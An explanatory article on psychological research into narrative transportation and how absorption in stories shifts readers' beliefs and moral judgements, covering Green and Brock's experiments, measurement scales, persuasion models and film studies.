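# How narrative transportation changes moral attitudes and what AI-generated stories may do

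## What narrative transportation is

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. Psychologists study it because absorbed readers tend to move towards the beliefs and judgements the story expresses, a change known as narrative persuasion.

Much of the research goes back to a nine-page text called "Murder at the Mall". A college student, Joan, and her little sister Katie go to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient with a history of violence stabs Katie to death. For *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Green and Brock adapted the text from *How We Die*, a bestseller in which the physician Sherwin Nuland explained what happens to the body when people die. Nuland was not arguing about mental hospitals, and the story contains no statement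 about how to run them.

Green and Brock nonetheless asked their undergraduate readers whether psychiatric patients who live in an institution should be free to go out into the community during the day, and whether those with passes should go unsupervised. The students marked their agreement on a scale from 0 to 60. Other questions asked how likely a fatal stabbing at an Ohio mall was, with options from once every 50 years to once a week, and whether people mostly get what they deserve. The more absorbed readers leaned towards answers that fitted the story, which researchers call "story-consistent". An answer can be story-consistent without being true, since one killing, however vivid, is poor evidence about psychiatric patients in general.

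### From a metaphor to a questionnaire

The psychologist Richard Gerrig introduced the idea of transportation in his 1993 book *Experiencing Narrative Worlds*, where he compared a reader to a traveller. The traveller performs certain actions, goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of the home world and comes back somewhat changed. For a reader, losing access can mean not noticing that someone has entered the room, or not thinking of facts that contradict the story while it lasts. Green and Brock kept the metaphor but defined transportation in psychological terms, as a merging of attention, imagery and feeling, with all of a person's mental capacities focused on the narrative.

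That definition probably overstates how completely readers lose touch with the real world. In their review *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) say that absorption rises and falls during a story, with attention increasing at suspenseful points. They also cite Tchernev and colleagues (2023), who found that people who were more absorbed thought more about themselves and the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had left both behind. Green and Appel explain that such thoughts occur within an overall experience of absorption.

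Green and Brock wrote a 15-statement questionnaire, the Transportation Scale, to measure how transported readers are. Readers rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Eleven statements suit any story, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". The other four ask about mental pictures of particular characters, such as "While reading the narrative I had a vivid image of Katie". Agreeing with a few of the statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", indicates less transportation, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 8, and a 2 counts as a 6. The total is between 15 and 105, although most researchers now report the average answer, between 1 and 7.

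Green and Brock tested whether the total score depends on the story by writing a duller version, "Bubbles in the Mall", in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles and nobody dies. Among 38 undergraduates, the murder story averaged 73.9 points and the duller one 62.3. The murder story scored higher, as expected, but both averages were above 60, the midpoint of the scale. A transportation score therefore means little on its own and is informative when a researcher compares two stories, or two groups of readers of the same story.

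Fifteen statements are a lot to rate after reading a two-page story, and many researchers shortened the list as they saw fit. In *The Transportation Scale*, Appel, Gnambs and colleagues found published versions with as few as three items, which made results hard to compare. They proposed a standard short form with six items: picturing oneself in the scene, mental involvement, wanting to know the ending, emotional impact, and a vivid image of each of the two main characters. A reader who answers 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 and 6 has a total of 36 and an average score of 6.0.

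Scores on the short and long forms are very closely correlated, typically at .94 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But in an online experiment with 301 adults, people who filled in the short form averaged 5.17 and people who filled in the long form averaged 4.52, so scores from the two forms can't be compared directly. The short form also leaves out a problematic statement, "The events in the narrative have changed my life". This statement describes a consequence of reading, and researchers testing whether absorption leads to change should not count change as part of absorption.

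### What readers cannot report

People complete the scale after the story ends, so it relies on their memory of how absorbed they were. A single score cannot show when during the story they were absorbed, and it may give too much weight to the last few minutes.

Researchers have looked for measures they can take while the story is running. In *Audience immersion*, Hammond, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) had 164 students watch seven short television clips and press one of two keys whenever they heard a high or a low tone. Viewers who are attending to the clip should respond more slowly because they have less attention to spare for the tone. Each extra point on a seven-point engagement questionnaire went with responses about 29 milliseconds slower, against an average response time of roughly one second. So the questionnaire partly reflects attention, though the relationship was modest (an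 average correlation of .22 within each viewer).

This agreement did not hold for a longer programme. Hammond, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Narrative predicts cardiac synchrony in audiences*, presented a 55-minute television drama to 60 people, half of whom only watched it and half of whom only listened. The researchers measured how closely each person's heart rate rose and fell in step with other people's, which they treat as a sign of shared absorption. Engagement questionnaires at the end did not predict this synchrony, but ratings that a separate group gave every 30 seconds predicted it weakly. The researchers suspect that people cannot remember 55 minutes well enough to sum up their engagement in a single judgement afterwards. Both experiments used engagement questionnaires other than the Transportation Scale, but one of these, the Narrative Engagement Scale, correlates with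 it at .73 to .86, so the findings very likely apply to the Transportation Scale too.

Physiological measures of absorption are not necessarily more accurate than questionnaires. In *Engagement in video and audio narratives*, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues (2020) found that people reported more involvement in video scenes, while their heart rate, skin conductance and temperature responded more to audio. The team, some of whom worked for the audiobook company Audible, took this as evidence that audio engages people more deeply. But listening without pictures may take more effort, and effort also raises the heart rate. Green and Appel point out that a bodily or neural signal that accompanies absorption may also accompany many other processes.

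A more important limit for persuasion is that a transportation score reflects the reader as well as the text. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that people with relevant experience, such as having gay friends or relatives or knowing about American fraternities, were more absorbed in a story that touched on those themes. Absorbed readers who agree with a story may therefore have held those views before reading it. Green also found the link between absorption and agreement among readers without such experience, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Only an experiment that changes how absorbed people are can show what absorption causes.

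The questionnaire also has more mundane problems. *Measuring narrative transportation* (2015), a conference paper, compared a written and a filmed version of one narrative and found that many film viewers were puzzled by questions about imagining what they had just seen on a screen. *Sadness and being moved after tragic narrative exposure show opposing associations* used stories of about six minutes and an 11-item version of the questionnaire. Answers to the 11 items were so weakly related to one another that the researchers treated their transportation results as exploratory. Some studies that report "transportation" used a different questionnaire. For example, *Cinematic narrative transportation and prosocial tendencies in college students* used the Narrative Engagement Scale.

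### Identification, attachment and enjoyment

Three other responses to stories often accompany transportation, and everyday talk about "getting into" a book runs them all together.

Identification means taking on a character's viewpoint and goals. A reader who identifies with Joan sees the mall through her eyes and wants what she wants. Transportation concerns the story as a whole, and a reader can be gripped by the murder without adopting anyone's point of view. The Transportation Scale measures involvement in the narrative. *Empowering Stories*, a study of narratives with strong protagonists, measured identification by asking viewers whether they felt happy when good things happened to the protagonist and sad when bad things did.

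Nurit Tal-Or and Jonathan Cohen showed in *Understanding audience involvement* (2010) that identification and transportation can change separately. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2010), they showed 80 people altered versions of the film *The Brothers McMullen*. Each of four groups of twenty learned of either good or bad deeds, in either the hero's past or his future. Viewers who learned of good deeds identified more with the hero but were no more transported. Knowing about his future, which creates suspense, increased transportation without affecting identification. The groups were small and the study used only one film, but *Unpacking Engagement*, a review of 56 studies, also concludes that identification and transportation are distinct and play different parts in persuasion.

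Attachment to a character is also distinct from transportation. A reader can be fond of Katie and grieve for her while remaining an onlooker. When such a bond outlasts the story and comes to feel like friendship, psychologists call it a parasocial relationship, a one-sided tie to someone who does not know the reader exists. Viewers of a long-running series may have this tie to a character even if the latest episode bored them.

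Enjoyment is a judgment of how good the experience was. Absorption often contributes to it, as Green, Brock and Kaufman argued in *Understanding media enjoyment* (2004). In Tal-Or and Cohen's experiment, transportation predicted enjoyment, and identification did not improve the prediction. Unpleasant emotions can also add to enjoyment. In *Enjoyment of films as a function of narrative experience, perceived realism*, Bilandzic and Busselle (2011) point to research in which sadness and fear made people enjoy tragedy and horror more. But enjoyment and transportation don't always rise together. Green and Appel describe an experiment by Kidd and Castano (2013) in which readers enjoyed prize-winning literary stories less than popular fiction but reported about as much transportation into them. Asking whether an audience liked a story is therefore a poor substitute for asking how absorbed it was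 when the concern is the story's influence.

### What exactly changes

"The story changed people's minds" can mean at least five things. The table gives a question about "Murder at the Mall" for each. The first question is close to one Green and Brock asked; the others are illustrations.

| Outcome | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person takes to be true about the world | How often does someone die in a stabbing at an Ohio mall? |
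| Attitude | How favourably a person evaluates a thing, group or policy | How much do you favour day passes for psychiatric patients? |
| Moral judgement | A verdict that an act, person or practice is right or wrong | Was it wrong to let a man with a history of violence out alone? |
| Social norm | What people think others in their group do or approve of | Do most people in your town approve of day passes? |
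| Behaviour | What a person actually does | Does the reader sign a petition against day passes? |

A change in one row does not guarantee a change in the next. A reader may come to think that stabbings are common but still favour day passes, because most patients never hurt anyone. Another may condemn the decision to release this man but think no worse of patients as a group. A third may come to oppose day passes but never sign anything.

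Published research does not always distinguish between beliefs, attitudes and moral judgements. Green and Brock use "beliefs" for nearly everything they measured, including whether patients *should* be free to go out, which is closer to an attitude. For another of their stories, about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, the list of beliefs included "A person should lay down their life for their best friend", which is a moral judgement. The wording of a question is therefore a better guide to what changed than the label on the result.

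### How to read an effect size

Studies of persuasion use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD). The SD measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. The effect size, often written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread:

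*d* = (average of the story group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

The comparison group often reads an unrelated text, or placebo story, so that both groups have read something.

In the online experiment by Appel and colleagues, some participants read a short story as written, while others read it with its ten sections in scrambled order. Average transportation was 4.96 for the intact stories and 4.71 for the scrambled ones, with an SD of about 1.1. Dividing the difference of 0.25 by 1.1 gives an effect of roughly 0.22 SD.

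An effect size in standard deviations (SD) can be expressed as the share of the story group that scores above the comparison group's median, the score that half of the comparison group exceeds. With no effect, that share is 50%. If scores are normally distributed and the story shifts the whole distribution upwards without changing its shape, the share rises to about 54% for a shift of 0.1 SD, 61% for 0.28 SD, and 69% for 0.5 SD.

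The same shifts look smaller on the original scale. Green and Brock added up the answers to their two questions about psychiatric patients to form an index from 0 to 120, and readers' scores had a standard deviation (SD) of about 21. A shift of 0.1 SD is therefore about 2 points, and a shift of 0.28 SD is about 6.

The change "from 50% to 54%" describes an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people a long way. The choice of threshold also matters. Suppose that only people more than two SDs above the comparison group's average feel strongly enough to act. They make up about 2.3% of that group, and a shift of 0.28 SD would almost double their share, to about 4.3%. More people would still cross a threshold near the middle.

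## How a story changes a reader's mind

The influence of "Murder at the Mall" is hard to explain with the theories of persuasion that dominated psychology in the 1990s. In the best known of these, the elaboration likelihood model, people either think through a message's arguments or rely on a shortcut, such as trusting an expert. The story contains no argument about psychiatric patients for readers to think through. Green and Brock also found that students who enjoy hard thinking were no more or less likely than others to hold beliefs that matched the story, although this trait usually affects how people respond to arguments.

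Psychologists have proposed four other processes. A gripping story may keep readers from objecting. Readers may also believe what they read by default, remember a story's scenes the way they remember events they witnessed, or adopt a character's point of view. All four processes could operate in the same reader, but each proposal can be tested and could turn out to be wrong.

### Fewer objections

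People often argue in their heads with a claim they dislike, which psychologists call counterarguing. Readers absorbed in a story may leave its implications unchallenged, because following the plot takes attention and stopping to dispute a point would spoil the experience. If this is right, absorbed readers should raise fewer objections, and a story's advantage over a plain argument should be largest among people who disagree with the message. The explanation would be doubtful if absorbed readers objected as much as other readers but their attitudes still moved towards the story's message.

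Objections to a story are hard to observe. Green and Brock first asked students to list the thoughts they had while reading, a standard way to detect counterarguing. Students wrote things like "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", and hardly anyone disputed what the story implied about patients or violence. In their second experiment, they therefore asked students to go back over the text and circle "false notes", passages that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11.

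This result fits the explanation but has two weaknesses. A student who circles an implausible detail isn't necessarily objecting to the idea that patients should stay indoors. Noticing false notes may also have kept some students from becoming absorbed, rather than the reverse.

Later studies found a similar pattern. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014), by van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, combined 132 results from 76 articles. Seven of these results, covering 2,373 people, measured the relationship between transportation and critical thoughts. The pooled correlation was −.20 (95% confidence interval −.34 to −.05). More absorbed people tended to have fewer critical thoughts, but this correlation corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in critical thoughts between people.

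Experiments that compare stories with other kinds of message give better evidence about cause. Ratcliff and Sun, in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled 15 effect sizes from nine such experiments and found that stories met less resistance on average. However, a story differs from an argument in many ways besides how absorbing it is, so this comparison can't show that absorption reduced the resistance.

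If lower resistance were enough to change minds, a correction of misinformation should work better as a story than as a plain statement. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* calls the evidence inconclusive. Some experiments that found no benefit used short fact-checks, which may have been too brief to absorb anyone. Experiments with favourable results often compared the story with no correction at all, so they can't show that the story form helped.

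### Acceptance by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people initially believe whatever they read or hear, and that rejecting a statement is a separate step that takes effort. People may skip that step when they are busy or see no reason to check. Gerrig applied this idea to fiction. In his account, readers believe what they read in a novel by default and have to work to disbelieve it, which reverses the common idea that they suspend their disbelief when they start reading.

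According to this explanation, a story can change a reader's mind simply by asserting something the reader doesn't check. The reader need not be absorbed, although absorption could make checking less likely. The explanation predicts that even plainly false claims in a story will have some effect on what readers believe, and that the effect will be smaller when readers are able to check the claims and have a reason to.

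Gerrig and Prentice tested the first prediction in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991). Their participants read a story in which the characters discussed real-world topics and treated some false claims as true, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Participants then judged whether statements were true in the real world. They took longer to reject a false claim if the characters had treated it as true, which suggests that it had mixed with what they already knew. A second experiment found signs that readers also kept the fictional information separate, and Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers store it in a hybrid form. Because these response times come from claims that participants rejected, they show interference with knowledge more clearly than a change of belief.

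Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) measured belief more directly by asking students how far they agreed with weak or false claims from a story. Students became more accepting of the claims, but only when the story was set at another university. This fitted the theory well, since readers who know the campus have more knowledge to check the story against. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reported three exact replications. Acceptance of the claims rose consistently, but the effect of the setting did not reappear. This makes the basic finding look solid but casts doubt on one of the best clues to its cause.

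In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried three ways to make readers more critical. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. Giving them easier texts, which should have left more mental capacity for checking, didn't help either. Their reliance fell only when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, and even then it did not disappear. Lack of capacity is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Readers seem able to check fiction to some degree but rarely do unless something keeps reminding them.

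However, acceptance by default cannot be enough to persuade readers. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that fiction about conspiracies did not make people's beliefs more conspiratorial. Readers may absorb a passing remark about an unfamiliar medical fact more easily than a view of how the world works, because many already have an opinion about the latter.

### Images remembered like experience

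When a story describes a stabbing in a shopping mall in concrete detail, the reader pictures it, and the picture may stay in memory. Memories of real events also tend to be concrete. Someone who later considers how dangerous malls are may therefore draw on the imagined stabbing much as a witness would draw on a real one, and personal experience strongly influences attitudes. If this explanation is right, readers who form vivid pictures should change their attitudes more than readers who don't.

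Green and Brock noticed that many students forgot whether they had read fact or fiction. The most common mistake was to report that a story labelled as fiction had really happened, as one would expect if readers confuse vivid images with memories of real events. But the students may have misunderstood the question and said whether the story seemed plausible. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also argues that source monitoring, or working out where a memory came from, cannot by itself explain how people tell fact from fiction.

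Green and Brock found that readers' scores on the full Transportation Scale predicted their beliefs, but their answers to the statements about mental imagery alone did not consistently do so.

Absorption in a story seems to depend on how vivid the pictures are, whether the reader or a film supplies them. In the first experiment in *Empowering Stories*, 77 participants either watched excerpts from Disney films or read the same scenes as text. People who had trouble forming mental images were more absorbed in the films (5.3 on the seven-point scale) than in the texts (4.2). For people with vivid imaginations, the medium made no reliable difference. These results give reason to doubt Green and Brock's initial expectation that reading would be more absorbing than watching a film because readers have to create the pictures themselves. This part of the study concerned absorption and did not test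 whether better pictures led to more persuasion.

### Taking a character's side

A reader who identifies with a character may keep some of that character's judgements after the story ends. If two characters disagree, readers' judgements should shift towards those of the character they identify with, even when all the readers are equally absorbed in the story. Identification would not explain the shift if readers' judgements moved just as far towards those of a character whose viewpoint they never shared.

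Liking a character is easier to measure than identifying with one, but it does not explain much of a story's effect on beliefs. In Green and Brock's study, the more absorbed students rated Katie and her older sibling more favourably, but these ratings helped to explain only one of the four belief measures, agreement that "crime doesn't pay".

*Empowering Stories* measured identification directly. Participants read or watched stories with either determined heroines, such as Pocahontas, or passive ones, such as Cinderella. Among highly absorbed participants, confidence in their ability to cope rose by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale after the stories with determined heroines and fell by 0.05 after those with passive ones. Less absorbed participants showed no such difference, but the contrast between more and less absorbed participants narrowly missed statistical significance. Identification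 made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the plots conveyed the message by rewarding courage, and that identification matters more when a character expresses the message.

### Where the models disagree

Three models combine these processes in different ways. In Green and Brock's transportation-imagery model (2002), absorption causes persuasion, especially through the mental pictures that come with it. These pictures become linked to readers' beliefs and change them. How absorbed readers become depends on their imagination, the quality of the story and the circumstances of reading.

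Michael Slater and Donna Rouner's extended elaboration likelihood model (2002) is mainly about the objections people raise to a message. In the original model, people examine arguments carefully when an issue affects them personally. Slater and Rouner replaced this personal stake with absorption in the story and identification with its characters. Absorption and identification both make people raise fewer objections, so they may accept a message in a story that they would reject in a speech.

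Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) starts from the reasons people resist persuasion. Some people resent being told what to do, and a story can make its attempt to influence them less obvious. Others argue back, but absorption in the story and identification with its characters should reduce this. Others think a danger doesn't apply to them, and they may feel more vulnerable after seeing it happen to a character they identify with.

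All three models predict that absorption and persuasion rise together, so an experiment that measures only those two things cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more clearly in special cases, such as a reader who has no opinion about day passes for psychiatric patients and therefore no objections to raise. The transportation-imagery model still predicts that a story with a vividly described murder will change this reader's attitude. If stories persuade by removing objections, it should have little effect.

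The two models also differ on how an obvious lecture affects a hospital drama's power to persuade. In Moyer-Gusé's model, viewers who notice the lecture may resist it even if they remain absorbed, whereas in the transportation-imagery model, the lecture makes the drama less persuasive only if it makes it less absorbing. Moyer-Gusé's model also allows a well-loved character to persuade viewers during a dull episode, which is hard to explain if persuasion depends on absorption.

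### Green and Brock's four experiments

Green and Brock wanted to know whether absorption causes persuasion, and whether it matters if readers think a story is true. They varied the story's label in all four experiments and the reading instructions in the last three.

| Experiment | Students | What Green and Brock varied | Effect of instructions on transportation (15–105) | Effect of instructions on beliefs |
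|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Label: newspaper report or short story | No instructions | No instructions |
| 2 | 69 | Label; imagine being Joan, read attentively, or look for difficult words | Averages of 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0, not a reliable difference | None |
| 3 | 274 | Label, with a doctor's dream as a third option; imagine being Joan or read attentively | None | None |
| 4 | 258 | Label; read attentively or look for difficult words | 63.8 for attentive readers, 59.0 for word-hunters | 4.86 for attentive readers, 4.65 for word-hunters (out of 7) |

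The first three experiments all used "Murder at the Mall", and students who were more absorbed in the story tended to give answers more consistent with it. In the largest experiment, the more and less absorbed halves differed by about 0.3 SD in their estimates of violence and 0.16 SD in their opinions about psychiatric patients, though the second difference was not statistically reliable. Instructions meant to change how absorbed students were failed to do so. Some students told to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old said they got caught up in the murder and forgot to look.

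The fourth experiment used the milder story about the boy and his dog, and this time the instructions worked. Students who hunted for difficult words were less absorbed, and their beliefs about loyalty and friendship were about a third of a standard deviation less consistent with the story. A comparison group that had not read the story averaged 4.50, lower than either group of readers.

Looking for difficult words could also have made students miss parts of the story. Students who did this made slightly more mistakes on a short memory test, an average of 0.51 against 0.11. When Green and Brock adjusted for these mistakes, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .10). It remained significant (*p* = .04) when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension, the number of story elements students mentioned in their thoughts. The experiment therefore provides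 some evidence, but not strong evidence, that absorption changes beliefs.

Labeling the story as fiction or nonfiction had no effect on absorption in any of the experiments and little effect on beliefs. This was hard to interpret at first, because about a third of the students in the third experiment misremembered whether the story was true. In the fourth, Green and Brock made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards, and the label still made no difference to beliefs.

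A label may sometimes matter. Among students in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the murder was real were more in favour of restricting patients (95.7 against 84.5 on the 120-point index). But students who remember a label may differ from those who forget it, so this comparison is no longer between randomly chosen groups. In the first experiment, students who remembered the label correctly gave higher estimates of violence if they had read the story as fiction.

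### What mediation can and cannot show

Van Laer and colleagues found that, across many studies, transportation (absorption in a story) correlated at .57 with emotional responses, .44 with attitudes, .31 with intentions and .26 with beliefs. They define attitude as how positively someone evaluates the story's plot, so the .44 may partly reflect liking for the story. The correlation with beliefs (95% confidence interval .21 to .30) is a better guide to whether people accept what a story implies.

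None of these correlations shows that absorption came first. Half the readers of "Murder at the Mall" might already oppose day passes and find the story gripping, while the other half support them and find it manipulative. Even if the story changed nobody's mind, a researcher who questioned these readers afterwards would find that the more absorbed ones were more opposed to day passes.

Researchers often go a step further and test for mediation, meaning that a story affects beliefs by way of absorption. The calculation has two parts:

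- *a* is how much the story, or some other treatment, increases absorption.
- *b* is how much beliefs differ with each extra unit of absorption, among people who received the same treatment.

The indirect effect is *a* × *b*. If a treatment raises absorption by 0.5 SD (*a*), and each SD of absorption is associated with a 0.4 SD difference in beliefs (*b*), the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 SD. The treatment's total effect is this product plus any effect on beliefs that doesn't go through absorption.

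Randomly assigning readers to stories makes *a* a genuine effect, but *b* may not be one, because researchers usually can't assign who becomes absorbed. In the example about day passes, *b* would be positive because people who already opposed the passes were more absorbed in the story. If the murder story was also more absorbing than the placebo story, *a* would be positive too, and the analysis would show a positive indirect effect even though the story had persuaded no one.

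The order of the questions can add to the problem. In Green and Brock's first experiment, students answered questions about their beliefs before they rated how absorbed they had been in the story, so thinking about their beliefs may have affected the ratings.

Green and Brock asked 50 students for their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read the murder story. These beliefs did not significantly predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption did predict how far their answers about psychiatric patients and a just world changed. This makes it less likely that prior agreement fully explains the link between absorption and attitude change. But with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker relationship between earlier beliefs and absorption. A trait such as being generally easy to influence might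 also make people both more absorbed and more persuadable.

### Changing absorption itself

The best way to address these doubts is to vary how absorbed people are while keeping the story the same. The second experiment in *Empowering Stories* did this with film reviews. Fifty-six people watched *Butterfly Circus*, a 23-minute film about a man born without arms and legs who becomes a circus star. Beforehand, half read a review that praised the acting, suspense and emotional power, and half read one that criticised them. The researchers had measured everyone's beliefs at least a week earlier and used the results to form two groups with nearly identical starting beliefs.

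People who read the good review were more absorbed (6.05 compared with 5.36 on a seven-point scale). Their belief that they control what happens in their own lives also grew more (by 0.28 points compared with 0.06 on a six-point scale). Both differences were about 0.7 SD. The study's estimate of the indirect effect through absorption was 0.21 SD, which implies that *b* was about 0.3 and that absorption accounts for about 30% of the total effect. This estimate is very uncertain because the sample was so small (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.58 SD).

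This is better evidence than a correlation between absorption and beliefs, because the reviews changed both and the groups began with the same beliefs. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of absorption. The good review also increased identification with the hero, and ratings of identification and absorption were so closely correlated (.76) that the study can't show which mattered. A good review might also have led people to look for an uplifting message. The reviews had no effect on a similar measure, people's general confidence that they can cope with difficulties. The researchers suspect that its four-point scale was too coarse to register small changes, but they say their data do not prove causation.

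*Empowering Stories* cites other experiments, by De Graaf and colleagues and by Zwarun and Hall, in which changing how absorbed readers were did not produce a corresponding change in how persuaded they were. Absorption probably contributes to persuasion, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to change absorption while keeping everything else the same.

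## How stories shift moral judgements

A moral judgement usually combines a general principle with a view of the case. Someone who condemns the decision to let the killer in "Murder at the Mall" out alone may hold that hospitals must not expose the public to serious danger, and also believe that psychiatric patients on day passes are seriously dangerous. The story could change the judgement by changing either of these. Readers who come to overestimate how often patients kill will condemn more day passes under the same principle. Readers who come to think that public safety always outweighs a patient's freedom have changed their principle, and they should also judge differently about prisoners on parole or people with infectious diseases.

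Accurate figures about violence could correct a false impression of patients, but they would do little to change the mind of a reader who now values freedom less. Researchers who ask only about day passes can't distinguish between these two readers.

### Liking a character, then making excuses

In the 1970s, the psychologist Dolf Zillmann began to develop disposition theory, which explains why people enjoy drama. He described viewers as constant moral monitors who first approve or disapprove of what characters do, and then like or dislike the characters as a result. Viewers hope that the characters they like will do well and that the others will get what they deserve, and they enjoy the ending if it fulfils these hopes.

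The media psychologist Arthur Raney argued in 2004 that viewers often do the opposite, taking a side before they judge what the hero does. Experienced viewers can pick out the hero within minutes from the casting or the hero's place in the plot, before the hero has done anything to earn approval. They want to stay on the hero's side, so they interpret the hero's actions generously. Raney called this moral disengagement, a term the psychologist Albert Bandura had used for the ways people excuse their own bad conduct, such as pointing to a worthy goal or blaming the victim. Someone watching a heist film can excuse the thieves in the same way, by reasoning that the casino owner is a crook and that his insurance will cover the loss.

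Liking a character depends on more than virtue. Green and Appel note that people are most likely to want to resemble characters who are intelligent and attractive, and neither quality makes a character morally good.

Disposition theory concerns how viewers judge characters, and does not by itself imply that they become more lenient towards real thieves. A viewer who excuses the theft because the victim is a crook has made a familiar kind of exception, and may still judge shoplifters as harshly as before. To show that the leniency extends to other thieves, researchers would have to ask viewers about thieves they have no reason to like.

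### Which moral concern comes to mind

People usually care about several moral concerns at once, and a story may affect which of them they think of. Ron Tamborini's 2011 model of intuitive morality and exemplars assumes that people have quick gut reactions to harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. An exemplar is a vivid example of one of these concerns, such as a soldier who dies for his friends. According to the model, watching him makes loyalty come to mind more easily for a while, and seeing such stories repeatedly could make the change last. The model also predicts that viewers will then choose more stories in which loyalty prevails.

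In the short-term part of the model, a story can shift a viewer's judgement without changing their principles. For example, a viewer who values both loyalty and fairness might be asked whether an employee should report a colleague's fraud. The viewer might lean one way after a war film and the other way after a courtroom drama, while valuing both concerns as much as before.

In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) found that people's judgements about moral dilemmas depended partly on whether the dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to the consequences of the choice. If a short dilemma can shift judgements by directing attention, an absorbing film probably can too, at least until the viewer starts to think about something else.

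### Seeing what follows

Stories also show what happens after a choice, so readers may learn by observation, which *Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition* (2021) describes as a route from fiction to moral change. Readers who see a character rewarded for honesty may come to value honesty, especially if they identify with the character. But the same process would teach dishonesty if the plot rewarded it, and some psychologists worry that stories could erode moral boundaries. According to the paper, lessons in dishonesty may be less common because readers typically prefer stories in which good behaviour turns out better than bad.

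*Bittersweet emotion and narrative transportation in streaming drama* (2026) applies similar ideas to long-running series. It proposes that viewers who follow how characters deal with obligation, fairness and reciprocity in a family may come to endorse the norms the drama presents.

A plot can also show whom a rule hurts. In the film *The Cider House Rules* (1999), an orphan called Homer learns medicine from a doctor who performs illegal abortions, but Homer refuses to perform them himself. He changes his mind when a young apple picker, Rose, becomes pregnant by her father. Mulligan and Habel (2011) used the film in *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Fictional Framing on Attitudes* to test whether fiction can change opinion on a divisive moral issue. They randomly assigned participants to watch it or to be in a control group. The viewers were more favourable to legal abortion in cases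 of incest, according to the passage from the paper quoted in The Dish's *Political Theater* (2014).

Incest is the case that the film dramatises. Many people who oppose abortion already make an exception for it, and others may have thought of it only as a survey category until they saw Rose in the film. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on political fiction, describes the result as viewers adopting a particular frame, or way of looking at the issue. That is a smaller change than giving up a principle. If the film had changed viewers' minds about whether a fetus has a right to life, their support should also have risen for abortions in quite different circumstances, such as poverty. The question was also about the law, and a person can think abortion is wrong but want it to be legal.

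When an audience knows little about an issue, much of a story's effect on moral judgements may come from the facts it conveys. For *After After Tiller*, researchers interviewed 49 people who had watched a documentary about third-trimester abortion. Viewers said they felt better informed about the patients and doctors and had become more supportive of legal access. The film was not fiction, and people are poor judges of how much something has changed them, so the interviews are better evidence of what viewers thought had changed than of how much the film changed them.

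A comparison of narrow and broad questions gives stronger evidence. Adkins and Castle, in *Moving Pictures?*, had 268 students watch one of three Hollywood films and told them the study was about film ratings. *The Rainmaker* is about a young man with leukaemia whose insurance company refuses to pay for a bone marrow transplant. The control film was about a small-town rock band. The students rated their opinions on health policy on scales from 1 to 5, about two weeks before the film and again straight afterwards.

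| Policy | Change after *The Rainmaker* | Change after the control film |
|---|---|---|
| New agency to oversee insurers | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Extending Medicare to the uninsured | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Government-run healthcare | +0.11 | +0.10 |

Support rose most for the policy closest to the plot and hardly at all, compared with the control group, for the broadest one. Adkins and Castle had predicted this, reasoning that politicians and the media had argued so much about government-run healthcare that one more message would make little difference. Another explanation is that the film gave students a reason to distrust insurers but no reason to rethink what governments are for. Either way, the students seem to have judged the film's villain by values they already held. These results concern opinions about policies, though, and the film might have had a different effect on whether students thought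 the company acted wrongly.

### When rebellion seems justified

Violence against a government is a harder test, because most people start out strongly opposed to it. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, which is set in a cruel imagined society. The first had 272 adults from an online job site, and the other two had 408 and 293 students. In each, one group read passages from *The Hunger Games* and watched about 18 minutes of clips from the films, in which a young woman called Katniss becomes the symbol of an uprising. A control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything.

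Participants rated how justified various actions are if people see a government as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The averages below combine the three experiments and cover 550 people.

| Action | *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

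The story made people somewhat more tolerant of violence, but on average they remained much closer to "never" than to "always". Agreement that violence is sometimes necessary for justice also rose by roughly eight points. The story had no effect on attitudes to civil disobedience, so it didn't make people keener on defying authority in general. Another dystopian series, *Divergent*, raised ratings for armed rebellion by about ten points in the first experiment, so the result doesn't depend on a single book.

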